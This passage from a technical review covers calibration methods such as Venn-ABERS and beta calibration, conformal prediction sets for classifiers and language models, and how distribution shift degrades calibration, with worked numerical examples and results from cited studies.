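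They also found that token probabilities often exceed 0.999 when a judge writes its answer in a structured format. An IVAP could still separate scores of 0.9991 and 0.9999 if answers with the lower score were right less often, but the software must report enough decimal places to distinguish them.

### Twenty-one classifiers on tabular data

The broadest comparison of Venn-ABERS with other corrections uses tables of data, such as financial or medical records, instead of text. Manokhin and Grønhaug trained 21 types of classifier on 30 two-class problems, using five different splits into training and test data for each problem. They applied five corrections, fitted on a calibration set taken from the training data. The table gives the average change from the uncorrected classifier for three of the corrections.

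| Correction | Log loss | Share of cases with lower log loss | Processor time per prediction run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-ABERS | −14.2% | 63.2% | +139.5% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −0.4% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | +47.1% |

Venn-ABERS had the largest average improvement and fewer cases of severe harm, but beta calibration helped more often. The pattern was the same for the Brier score, which changed by an average of −4.1% with Venn-ABERS and −3.9% with beta calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, so differences this small do not establish which method is better.

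Plain isotonic regression lowered the Brier score by 3.7%, almost as much as Venn-ABERS, but slightly raised the average log loss. Both results would be expected if the two methods fit similar curves and isotonic regression sometimes wrongly outputs a probability of 0 or 1. Vovk and Petej had also found Venn-ABERS better than plain isotonic regression in their first tests.

The fifth method, a recent package called Pearsonify, made log loss much worse. Temperature scaling was not among the five.

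The gains varied widely between classifiers. Platt scaling lowered log loss by almost 10% on average but helped in only half of the cases, so large gains in some cases must have outweighed losses in others. Some classifiers have much more room for improvement. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, may give the true class a probability of 0, and almost any correction then greatly reduces its log loss. A developer with a good classifier should not expect a gain of 14%.

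None of the corrections changed the decisions much. The largest average gain in accuracy was 0.008%, and AUROC changed by less than 1%.

The percentage increase in processor time makes Venn-ABERS seem slower than it is, because many of these classifiers predict so quickly that even a small addition is a large percentage. Platt scaling only evaluates a short formula, yet it added 47%, which suggests that much of the added time came from the software. The same Venn-ABERS search would add almost nothing to a transformer's prediction time.

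### Strong classifiers that get worse

Several of the best classifiers in the benchmark had a lower log loss without any correction. They included CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabICL, a transformer pretrained for tabular data. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026), a follow-up from May, examines this pattern in the same experiments.

The follow-up measures calibration with Spiegelhalter's $Z$. This is the difference between a classifier's Brier score and its expected score if its probabilities were correct, divided by the standard error. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. The measure needs no bins, but errors at different probabilities can cancel out. The table shows the effect of Venn-ABERS on three widely used programs that build sets of decision trees.

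| | CatBoost | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of $Z$ before correction | 1.88 | 5.61 | 8.70 |
| Change in size of $Z$ | −32.4% | −77.2% | −85.6% |
| Change in log loss | +2.1% | −6.5% | −12.6% |
| Change in Brier score | +2.2% | −1.5% | −5.0% |
| Change in AUROC | −0.6% | −0.7% | −0.6% |

By this measure, calibration improved for all three, even CatBoost. All three also lost about the same amount of AUROC, so they became slightly worse at separating the two classes. XGBoost and LightGBM were so badly calibrated that the correction outweighed this loss. CatBoost's calibration had little room to improve, and its log loss improved in only 24% of the tests.

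Manokhin attributes CatBoost's decline to noise added by the correction. In the original study, Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge another possible cause, which is that the corrected classifiers trained on fewer examples than the uncorrected ones. The experiments therefore measure the combined effect of the correction and the lost data. That is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to set data aside, but it doesn't show which of the two caused the decline.

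The paper also includes a proof that corrections such as Venn-ABERS cannot change AUROC, but the proof does not account for ties. For example, a correction that gives every case the same probability never reverses the order of two cases, yet it reduces AUROC to 0.5. Isotonic regression creates many ties among smaller groups of cases, so some of the measured loss in AUROC may come from the correction itself.

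For classifiers that rank well but are poorly calibrated, the follow-up recommends Venn-ABERS. Its own results support beta calibration just as strongly. Among the five classifiers of this kind, beta calibration lowered log loss slightly more for four and equally for the fifth, and it helped in more of the tests for all five. The differences were below one percentage point. (For XGBoost, this comparison gives a change of −10.8% with Venn-ABERS, which doesn't agree with the −12.6% in the table above.)

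Shaker and Hüllermeier found a similar trade-off in random forests. They compared seven corrections on 30 datasets and tested the differences for statistical significance. Venn-ABERS was in the best group on ECE but not on the Brier score, where the best group included an uncorrected random forest with default settings.

Some fine-tuned transformers also need little correction. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa to decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Its ECE before any correction ranged from 0.004 to 0.055 across four datasets. At the low end of that range, holding out training data for an IVAP would probably do more harm than good.

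### When Venn-ABERS is worth its cost

Venn-ABERS is easiest to justify for a model that is already trained, such as a language model that answers from a prompt. Calibration then doesn't reduce accuracy and only requires labelled examples. Giovannotti and Gammerman leave open how many are enough, but the group of 70 questions allows a rough estimate. Reducing its standard error from 0.06 to 0.03 would take about 280 examples, and other ranges of scores need their own, for a total of a few thousand labels. With only a few hundred, temperature or Platt scaling is a safer choice.

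If the model still needs fine-tuning, the size of the labelled dataset matters most in deciding whether to set some examples aside for calibration. Setting aside a quarter of more than 300,000 training examples barely lowered the F1 of Giovannotti's paraphrase models. With fewer than 10,000 examples, F1 fell by about a point on two of the three tasks. Someone who only needs the more likely label is better off keeping those examples for training. Someone who compares the probability with a cutoff, as a spam filter does, may benefit more from better calibration than from the extra point of F1.

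Computing time is rarely a reason to avoid using Venn-ABERS with a transformer. The model scores each calibration example once, which takes less computation than training on it for several epochs, so holding examples out can even reduce the total computing time. The exceptions are models such as TabICL that need little training but a lot of computation for each prediction.

Beta calibration is a strong alternative to Venn-ABERS if the user needs only a single probability. It performed about as well on tabular data and is simpler to run, although neither Giovannotti's study nor the Llama 2 experiment tested it on language tasks. Venn-ABERS is the better choice if the user wants the validity guarantee or will use the gap between its two probabilities as a warning about sparse data. It also suits cases with enough labels to estimate a correction that may not follow a simple formula.

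Before adopting any correction, a developer should compare the corrected model with an uncorrected one trained on all the available data, including the examples that would otherwise be used for calibration. Comparing corrected and uncorrected scores from the same model, trained on the smaller set, would miss the effect of losing those training examples.

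## Conformal prediction and its use with language models

Temperature scaling and Venn-ABERS prediction give each label a probability, while conformal prediction gives each example a set of labels. It guarantees that these sets contain the true label at least as often as the user chooses, for example 90% of the time. Like the Venn-ABERS guarantee, this one holds for any model and requires only exchangeable data. Most sets contain one or two labels if the model is good, but they are too large to be useful if it is poor.

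### The split conformal algorithm

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration set out of training. It requires a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that measures how badly label $y$ fits example $x$. A popular choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the label. For an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the steps are:

1. Train the model without the calibration set.
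2. Compute the nonconformity score of each of the $n$ calibration examples with its true label.
3. Sort these $n$ numbers and take the $k$th smallest as the cut-off $\hat{q}$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
4. For a new example, output every label whose nonconformity score is at most $\hat{q}$.

Suppose a classifier sorts news articles into politics, business, science and sport, and there are 19 calibration articles. Their nonconformity scores, in order, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.64, 0.77 and 0.93. With an error rate of 10%, $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest value, 0.77. The prediction set therefore includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.23.

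If a new article gets probabilities of 0.55 for politics, 0.30 for business, 0.10 for science and 0.05 for sport, its set is {politics, business}. An article with a probability of 0.96 for sport gets the set {sport}.

The same steps work for predicting a number. If the nonconformity score is the distance between the prediction and the true value, the output is an interval that extends $\hat{q}$ on either side of the prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* calls the choice of nonconformity score "the single most important decision" in using the method, because it determines how large the sets are and which examples get the larger ones.

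### Why the sets contain the true label often enough

The new article's true label is unknown, but it also has a nonconformity score. If the 20 articles are exchangeable and no scores tie, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the true label exactly when the score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which means its rank is 18 or lower. The chance of that is 18/20, or 90%.

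For any $n$ and any $\alpha$ of at least $1/(n+1)$, the same argument gives

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \Pr\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for the new example and the brackets mean rounding up. Ties can only raise the coverage. The proof never uses the accuracy of the model, but, as with an IVAP, the calibration examples must play no part in training the model or choosing the nonconformity score.

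With fewer than nine calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is larger than $n$. No cut-off is then high enough, so the method must output every label. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples.

The guarantee is marginal, so coverage with a particular calibration set may be below 90%. If the articles are independent draws, coverage with 19 calibration examples varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and it is below 80% for about 8% of sets. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

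### How a prediction set differs from a calibrated probability

A calibrated predictor gives a probability for a single label, such as 0.55 for politics, which a user can weigh against the consequences of a mistake. The conformal set {politics, business} gives no probability for either label. Its 90% coverage is an average over all articles, not the probability that this particular set contains the true label. For example, a set with all four labels always contains the true one, so if many sets are that large, the smaller ones can miss the true label more than 10% of the time.

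The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated. Only the order of the nonconformity scores matters, so applying the same strictly increasing function to all of them leaves every prediction set unchanged.

Poor scores make the sets larger. If a model's scores have nothing to do with the true label, the sets must include each label 90% of the time to meet a 90% guarantee. With four possible labels, that is an average of 3.6 labels per set. Users can tell from the size of the sets that the model is of little help.

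A very accurate model has the opposite problem, empty sets. In the news example, an error rate of 20% lowers the cut-off to the 16th smallest value, 0.52, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.48. An article with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 then gets no label.

With two labels and the usual nonconformity score, a classifier's accuracy determines whether some prediction sets contain both labels or some are empty. A classifier that is right 85% of the time must sometimes output both labels to reach 90% coverage, while one right 95% of the time must sometimes output neither to bring its coverage down to 90%. An empty set does not mean that neither label is right. A user can always add the most likely label, which cannot lower coverage, or choose a lower error rate.

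### Conformal p-values

In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) describe conformal prediction as a series of hypothesis tests, one for each label. The hypothesis is that the label is correct, and the set contains the labels that the tests do not reject. The p-value for label $y$ is

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s(x, y)\}}{n + 1},$$

where $S_1, \dots, S_n$ are the calibration scores and $\#$ counts how many meet the condition. It is the share of examples, counting the new one, whose fit is at least as bad as that of the new example with this label. The set consists of all labels with a p-value above $\alpha$. For the article on politics or business, the values are:

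| Label | Probability | Nonconformity score | Conformal p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Business | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Science | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Sport | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Politics has a p-value of 0.25 because four of the 19 calibration articles fit their true labels at least as badly as this article fits politics, and $(1+4)/20 = 0.25$. The p-value measures how often a true label fits at least this badly. The probability that the article is about politics also depends on how well the other labels fit, so it need not be 25%.

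The four p-values in the table add up to 0.55, but in other cases the sum can exceed 1. Suppose a model gives each of the four labels a probability of 0.25 for every article. All nonconformity scores are then equal, so every label has a p-value of 1, even though each may be right only a quarter of the time. The theory guarantees that the true label's p-value is 0.1 or lower in at most 10% of cases, and likewise for any other level.

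### Coverage within groups

Because the guarantee is marginal, coverage can be 90% overall but poor on hard questions, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

Without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input only with prediction sets so large that they are useless. A more modest aim is 90% coverage within each of a few chosen groups, such as medical and legal questions. Calculating a separate cut-off for each group from that group's calibration examples is one way to achieve this, because the rank argument then applies within each group.

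The groups can also be the labels. One compares the score for "sport" only with calibration articles that really are about sport, so that 90% of sport articles have "sport" in their sets. This requires enough examples of every label. If the calibration set has only five sport articles, every new article must have "sport" in its set.

Another approach is to choose a nonconformity score that gives larger sets to harder examples. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) score each label by adding its probability to the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it. For the politics article, the nonconformity scores are 0.55 for politics, 0.85 for business, 0.95 for science and 1 for sport. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, adding labels until the total reached 90% would give at least 90% coverage for every article. In practice they are not, so APS only tends to even out coverage. A variant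 called RAPS adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking, to keep the sets from growing too large.

Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, compared these scores on image classifiers. For a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the sets contained an average of 1.95 labels with the simple score of 1 minus the probability, 6.34 with APS and 2.71 with RAPS. In the 5% of classes where coverage was furthest from 90%, the average gap was 23 percentage points with the simple score, 16 with APS and 18 with RAPS. Coverage can't exceed 90% by more than 10 points, so it must have been too low in most of these classes. APS partly reduced this unevenness, but its sets were more than three times as large as those from the simple score.

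### What temperature scaling does to prediction sets

Dabah and Tirer calibrated probabilities with temperature scaling before building prediction sets from them. They fitted the temperature on one group of images and the conformal cut-off on another. The APS sets became larger, but overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90%, as the theory requires. The table shows values before and after temperature scaling.

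| Images and network | Fitted temperature | Labels per set, simple score | Labels per set, APS | Gap in worst classes, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 points |
| CIFAR-100, 50-layer ResNet | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 50-layer ResNet | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 points |

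Calibration barely changed the results with the simple score. With APS, it made coverage more even across classes but nearly doubled the average set size on the two harder datasets. The CIFAR-10 network was right 94.6% of the time, so at least 9% of its sets with the simple score were empty.

Dabah and Tirer prove that a temperature above 1 lowers the running totals that APS uses, and so lowers the cut-off too. The sets still tend to grow because the totals usually fall further for an easy example than for the hard ones that determine the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off comes from a hard example with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Its true label is the third, so the cut-off is 0.90. An easy example with probabilities of 0.88, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02 then gets a set of one label. At a temperature of 2, the cut-off falls to 0.84, but the easy example's totals fall to 0.62 for its first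 label and 0.79 for its first two, so its set has two labels.

They recommend using two temperatures, one fitted for calibration and applied to the probabilities that users see, and another chosen for the prediction sets. Lowering the second temperature makes the sets smaller, and raising it makes coverage more even. They tested only image classifiers, but their proofs apply to any softmax output.

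### Text classifiers and multiple-choice questions

Conformal prediction is easiest to apply to language tasks with a fixed list of labels. Giovannotti and Gammerman used it in 2021 with transformers that detect paraphrases. Other early examples include a BERT sentiment classifier by Maltoudoglou and colleagues and work by Dey and colleagues on filling in missing words and tagging parts of speech, both cited in *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

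A coverage guarantee for single words does not hold for whole sentences. In a 20-word sentence, if the prediction set for each word contains the right word 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 sets contain the right word only about 12% of the time.

A multiple-choice question has a short list of labels, so the standard algorithm applies directly. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from the MMLU exam. They applied softmax to the logits of the four answer letters and averaged the result over ten prompts, each with a different worked example. For each subject, they made 100 random splits of the questions, using half for calibration and half for testing.

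Coverage reached the 90% target in every subject, but most of the sets were large. The sets averaged 2.4 options in marketing, the subject with the smallest average, and 3.7 in formal logic. Random scores would give an average of at least 3.6, so the model's probabilities were of almost no use for excluding wrong answers in formal logic. Lowering the target to 80% reduced the averages to 1.6 in marketing and 3.2 in formal logic, where random scores would also give 3.2.

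Some sets were also larger than necessary. Average coverage in management was 94%, above the upper bound of 92% for 50 or more calibration questions if there are no ties.

The model's top answer was still right more often when the prediction set was small, so a user could accept the answer when the set contained one option and refer the other questions to a person. A calibrated probability would serve the same purpose without requiring the user to choose an error rate in advance.

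### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

A model that writes free text can produce an unlimited number of answers, so no program can check them all against a cut-off. The method of Quach and colleagues instead builds a set of sampled answers that is meant to contain at least one acceptable answer. It draws one answer at a time and rejects any that are too unlikely or too similar to earlier ones. It stops when a measure of confidence in the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

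If each sample had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, seven samples would be enough for a 90% chance of at least one acceptable sample, since $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$. In practice, the chance is unknown and differs between questions, so the method uses calibration data to choose its three thresholds, for likelihood, similarity and confidence.

For each combination of thresholds, one counts the calibration prompts whose set contains no acceptable answer. A statistical test then checks whether the true failure rate could still exceed the allowed rate $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 20% and there are 100 prompts. A combination with 13 failures passes at the 5% level, because a failure rate of 20% would produce so few failures only 4.7% of the time. With 14 failures the chance is 8%, and the combination does not pass. (These p-values test threshold settings, whereas the conformal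 p-values above test labels.)

Testing many combinations would let some pass by luck. Quach and colleagues therefore use part of the data to rank the promising combinations, test them in that order on the rest, and stop at the first that doesn't pass. The resulting guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(\Pr(\text{the set contains an acceptable answer} \mid \text{calibration set}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

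with $\delta = 0.05$ in their experiments. In this respect it is stronger than the usual marginal guarantee. At least 95% of calibration sets lead to thresholds that meet the target, so good calibration sets cannot make up for bad ones. It is still an average over prompts, so coverage can be lower for hard ones.

They tested the method on chest X-ray reports from a small image-to-text model, news summaries from T5-XL and trivia answers from LLaMA-13B. The average failure rate did not exceed the target on any task. On trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's likelihoods produced sets that were, on average over a range of targets, less than half as large as those from drawing a fixed number of samples.

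The limit of 20 samples restricts the coverage the method can guarantee. If a model produces no acceptable answer in 20 attempts on a quarter of questions, no thresholds can guarantee 80% coverage, and the method reports that it found none. The user also has to work out which answer in the set is acceptable. That is reasonable for a radiologist choosing among draft reports, but less so for someone who asked because they didn't know the answer.

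### Prediction sets without token probabilities

Quach and colleagues rely on the model's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. The method of Su and colleagues uses only sampled answers. Estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take up to 9,604 samples per question. But conformal prediction only requires ranking the answers correctly by probability, and 20 or 30 samples are enough for a rough ranking.

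Counts from 20 samples produce many ties, which make the sets larger than necessary. Su and colleagues therefore add two terms to the nonconformity score:

$$s = -F + \lambda_1 H - \lambda_2 M$$

Here $F$ is the share of samples that gave the answer, $H$ measures how varied the samples for the question are, and $M$ measures how similar the answer is in meaning to the most frequent one. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are chosen on separate data. In one test on trivia questions with an error rate of 20%, the extra terms reduced the average set size from nearly 6.5 answers to 4.27.

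They compared the method with standard split conformal prediction on token probabilities, using Llama-2-13B so that both were possible.

| Questions | Target coverage | Answers per set, sampling only | Answers per set, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| WebQuestions | 65% | 5.33 | 4.61 |
| WebQuestions | 50% | 1.06 | 1.39 |

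Sampling worked about as well as token probabilities, although it produced larger prediction sets on WebQuestions at the highest coverage target. Coverage was within half a percentage point of the target in all these cases.

Smaller sets are not always better. At a coverage target of 55% on TriviaQA, the average set size of 0.66 means that at least a third of the sets were empty. Always giving the most frequent answer would have been right 66.5% of the time, so a user would have been better off without the conformal sets. A target can also be too high for any set of sampled answers to reach. The method assigns an infinite nonconformity score to a correct answer that never appears among the samples, and if this happens for more than the allowed share of calibration questions, the cut-off is infinite too.

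### Removing claims until the rest are correct

Most users want one reliable answer rather than several candidates. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, keep a single answer and delete its least certain claims. If the answer is "Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and was the 16th US president", deleting the birthplace leaves a less specific but true answer.

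In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote an answer and split it into separate claims. It also wrote five more answers to the same prompt, and the confidence in each claim was the number of these answers that contained it. The method kept claims with confidence above a cut-off, and GPT-4 merged them into a new text.

Calibration uses the rank argument again, with one number per answer instead of one per label. Suppose an answer has four claims, which appear in 5, 4, 2 and 1 of the extra answers, and only the third is false. Removing the false claim means removing every claim with a count of 2 or less, including the true fourth claim, so the number for this answer is 2. With 19 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 18th smallest of these numbers. Removing every claim with a count at or below the cut-off leaves only correct claims in at least 90% of new answers.

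Mohri and Hashimoto checked by hand the claims in 50 answers for each of three kinds of prompt. Only 25% to 30% of GPT-4's short biographies contained no false claims. The method raised this share to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On questions that people typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by 15 percentage points, from about 78%. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10% of the claims.

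With so few examples, results depended on which ones were in the calibration set. The share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits.

An answer with no claims counts as correct, so the method can always meet its target by deleting everything. This makes the share of claims it keeps as important as the error rate. In an example from *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, and the method removed almost the whole answer at a 90% guarantee. Across several medical question datasets, it kept an average of 24% of the claims.

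### Keeping more of the answer and covering rare topics

Cherian and colleagues improve the method in two ways. First, they train a better confidence measure by combining four existing ones, weighted to keep as many claims as possible. This raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39% while maintaining the 90% guarantee.

They then let the guarantee vary between prompts. For each medical question, the method predicts what level of confidence would allow it to keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level with the answer. The shingles answer stays almost complete, with a stated 63% chance of containing no false claim. If $L$ is the stated chance, the guarantee is

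$$\Pr(\text{no false claims} \mid L \in I,\ X \in G) = \mathbb{E}(L \mid L \in I,\ X \in G)$$

for every chosen range $I$, such as 60% to 65%, and every chosen group $G$ of prompts. This is calibration within ranges, so the method returns to the kind of output that the rest of conformal prediction avoids, a probability for one particular answer. In tests with 2,354 calibration questions, the stated chances ran from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates. An honest 63% may be more useful than a 90% guarantee for an answer with hardly anything in it, but it's a weak assurance for medical advice.

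The guarantee for groups addresses uneven coverage. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo for biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages and grouped the people by page views. When they used a single cut-off for everyone, biographies of obscure people, whom the training data presumably covers less, had errors more often than intended. Their method calculates a cut-off from features of the prompt by quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of the nonconformity scores instead of their average. This kept error rates close to the target in every group. The method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

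These biographies were a difficult test because the confidence measures did not separate true claims from false ones well. Conformal prediction cannot make up for weak confidence measures, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims in each biography to keep a useful amount of text.

### Who decides what is correct

A factuality guarantee depends on accurate labels in the calibration set. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels by crowd workers. Labelling claims this way limits the calibration set to a few dozen answers, but the group guarantees of Cherian and colleagues need thousands. Cherian and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge whether a reference answer supported each medical claim. Language models had also written many of the reference answers.

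The method then guarantees only that the automatic judge would approve the remaining claims. Suppose the judge would approve every claim in 90% of the filtered answers, each answer has ten claims, and each approved claim has an independent 2% chance of being false. The share of answers free of false claims could then be as low as $0.9 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 74\%$, compared with the stated 90%.

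The same problem affects the work of Quach and colleagues, who counted a news summary as acceptable if its word overlap with a human summary was high enough. A summary can pass this test and still get a fact wrong. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the test never accepts an answer that a person would reject, though such a strict test makes the sets larger. If the test is too lenient, the guarantee is false. A developer can check for this by hand-labelling a random sample of the answers the test accepts.

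Removing claims from an answer can make it incoherent, even if every remaining claim is true. For example, deleting the third step of a proof can leave a fourth step that depends on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this with a graph that shows how the claims depend on each other. The method keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims that support it, and its guarantee covers both the truth of the claims and the logical order of the argument. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may not be available in practice.

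### Changing the model's settings after calibration

All these guarantees require the calibration scores and the new scores to come from the same procedure. Developers can break this condition without changing the questions or retraining the model, for instance by compressing its weights to save memory or adjusting its temperature.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured how coverage changes when a model is calibrated under one setting and tested under another. They used eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 12 settings, which combined three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. In one comparison on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they tested the models with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used the same setting. When it used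 one of the other 11, coverage averaged 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

Low temperatures caused most of the failures. Suppose calibration at a temperature of 1 gives a cut-off of 0.9, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.1 to enter the set. On a question with two plausible options, the wrong one has a logit 2 higher than the right one. The right option gets a probability of 0.12 and is included. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability drops to 0.018, so the set no longer contains it.

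The size of the effect varied between models and datasets, and in some cases coverage was higher than intended, so a developer can't correct for a change of settings with a fixed margin. If the settings in use are known, the simplest fix is to recalibrate under them. If they may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calculating a cut-off for each setting and using the largest, which guarantees 90% coverage under every setting but makes the sets larger.

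A change in the questions breaks exchangeability too. When Kumar, Lu and colleagues calibrated LLaMA-13B on high school computer science questions and tested it on business ethics questions, coverage fell to about 83%. Some versions of conformal prediction account for such changes by reweighting the calibration examples or adjusting the cut-off as new outcomes arrive.

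## What distribution shift does to accuracy and calibration

Every correction described so far assumes that new cases resemble the calibration set. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, such as a new style of spam or a change in who visits a clinic. It usually lowers a classifier's accuracy, and confidence tends to fall by less, so the classifier becomes overconfident. A correction fitted before the shift often removes only part of this overconfidence and sometimes makes the probabilities worse.

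### Three kinds of shift

Let $P$ be the distribution of the old data and $Q$ that of the new data, with inputs $X$ and labels $Y$.

- In an input shift, or covariate shift, $P(X) \neq Q(X)$ but $P(Y \mid X) = Q(Y \mid X)$. A spam filter meets more newsletters than before, but any given message is as likely to be spam as it always was.
- In a class-frequency shift, or label shift, $P(Y) \neq Q(Y)$ but $P(X \mid Y) = Q(X \mid Y)$. Spam becomes rarer but looks the same.
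- In a relation shift, or concept shift, the link between input and label itself changes. Spammers copy the wording of delivery notices, so a message with that wording is now more likely to be spam.

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier in use when a pandemic breaks out. The X-rays of infected people look the same as before but are much more common, so this is a class-frequency shift.

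### When a condition becomes rarer

Suppose a diagnostic model is calibrated on 1,000 patients, half of whom have a condition. It gives a probability of 0.8 to 200 of the 500 patients with the condition and to 50 of the 500 without it. Of these 250 patients, 80% have the condition, which matches the predicted probability.

Now the condition's frequency drops to 10%. If patients within each group look the same as before, the model gives 0.8 to 40 of the 100 patients with the condition and to 90 of the 900 without it. Only 40 of these 130 patients have it, so the 0.8 should be 0.31. In general, if the frequency changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a calibrated probability $p$ should become $p'$, where

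$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Here the last factor is 1/9, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 4 to 9.

A correction curve fitted on the old patients fails because it reflects the old frequency. The right adjustment adds $\log(1/9) = -2.2$ to every patient's log-odds. Temperature scaling cannot make this adjustment at any temperature, because it leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged when the correct value is now 0.1. Platt scaling can make it through its shift term, but only if that term is fitted to labelled patients from the new population.

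Accuracy may not change when the frequency of a condition does. Suppose a simpler model gives every patient a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and is right for 90% of patients with the condition and 90% of those without it. Its accuracy is 90% at any frequency. But if 10% of 1,000 patients have the condition, the model gives 0.9 to 90 patients who have it and 90 who don't, so the 0.9 should be 0.5. The usual ECE for the chosen class is still zero, because the model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time.

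### When the mix of inputs changes

A model that gave the exact probability of each label for every input would stay calibrated under any input shift. A correction curve depends only on the score, so it is right only on average over the inputs that share a score, and a shift can change that average. Suppose half the messages that a spam filter scores 0.8 are newsletters, of which 60% are spam, and half are invoices, all of which are spam. Overall, 80% of these messages are spam. If newsletters come to make up three quarters of them, only 70% are spam.

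Pan, Lu and colleagues (2020) found in *Field-aware Calibration* that a network predicting loan defaults ranked borrowers well but overestimated the risk in some US states and underestimated it in others. Such errors can offset each other and so stay hidden in an average over all borrowers. A lender that expanded into new states would change how far they offset each other.

In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) simulated a pure input shift and corrected a small network's probabilities by isotonic regression on data from before the shift. Among cases with a corrected probability between 0.7 and 0.8, 70% to 80% of the old cases were positive, but nearly all of the new ones were. On the new data, the corrected probabilities could be further from calibration than the network's original ones.

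### When the same input gets a different label

If 20% of messages that look like delivery notices are spam, a well-fitted calibration curve gives them a spam probability of 0.2. After spammers copy the wording, the rate may be 70%, but the messages look the same, so the model computes the same score and the curve still returns 0.2. Input shifts and class-frequency shifts usually change the unlabelled data, for example how often each score occurs, but a relation shift may not, so the only sure way to detect one is to collect new labels.

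### Corrupted photographs and scrambled advertisements

The best-known measurements date from 2019 and 2020, before today's language models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image networks on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also trained models to predict clicks on online advertisements, and simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the category codes with random ones.

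They compared uncorrected networks with temperature scaling fitted on clean data, an ensemble, and dropout. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network and averages many runs. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over all the shifted test sets. A quarter of the test sets have an ECE above the upper quartile.

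| Data | | Uncorrected | Temperature | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.174 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
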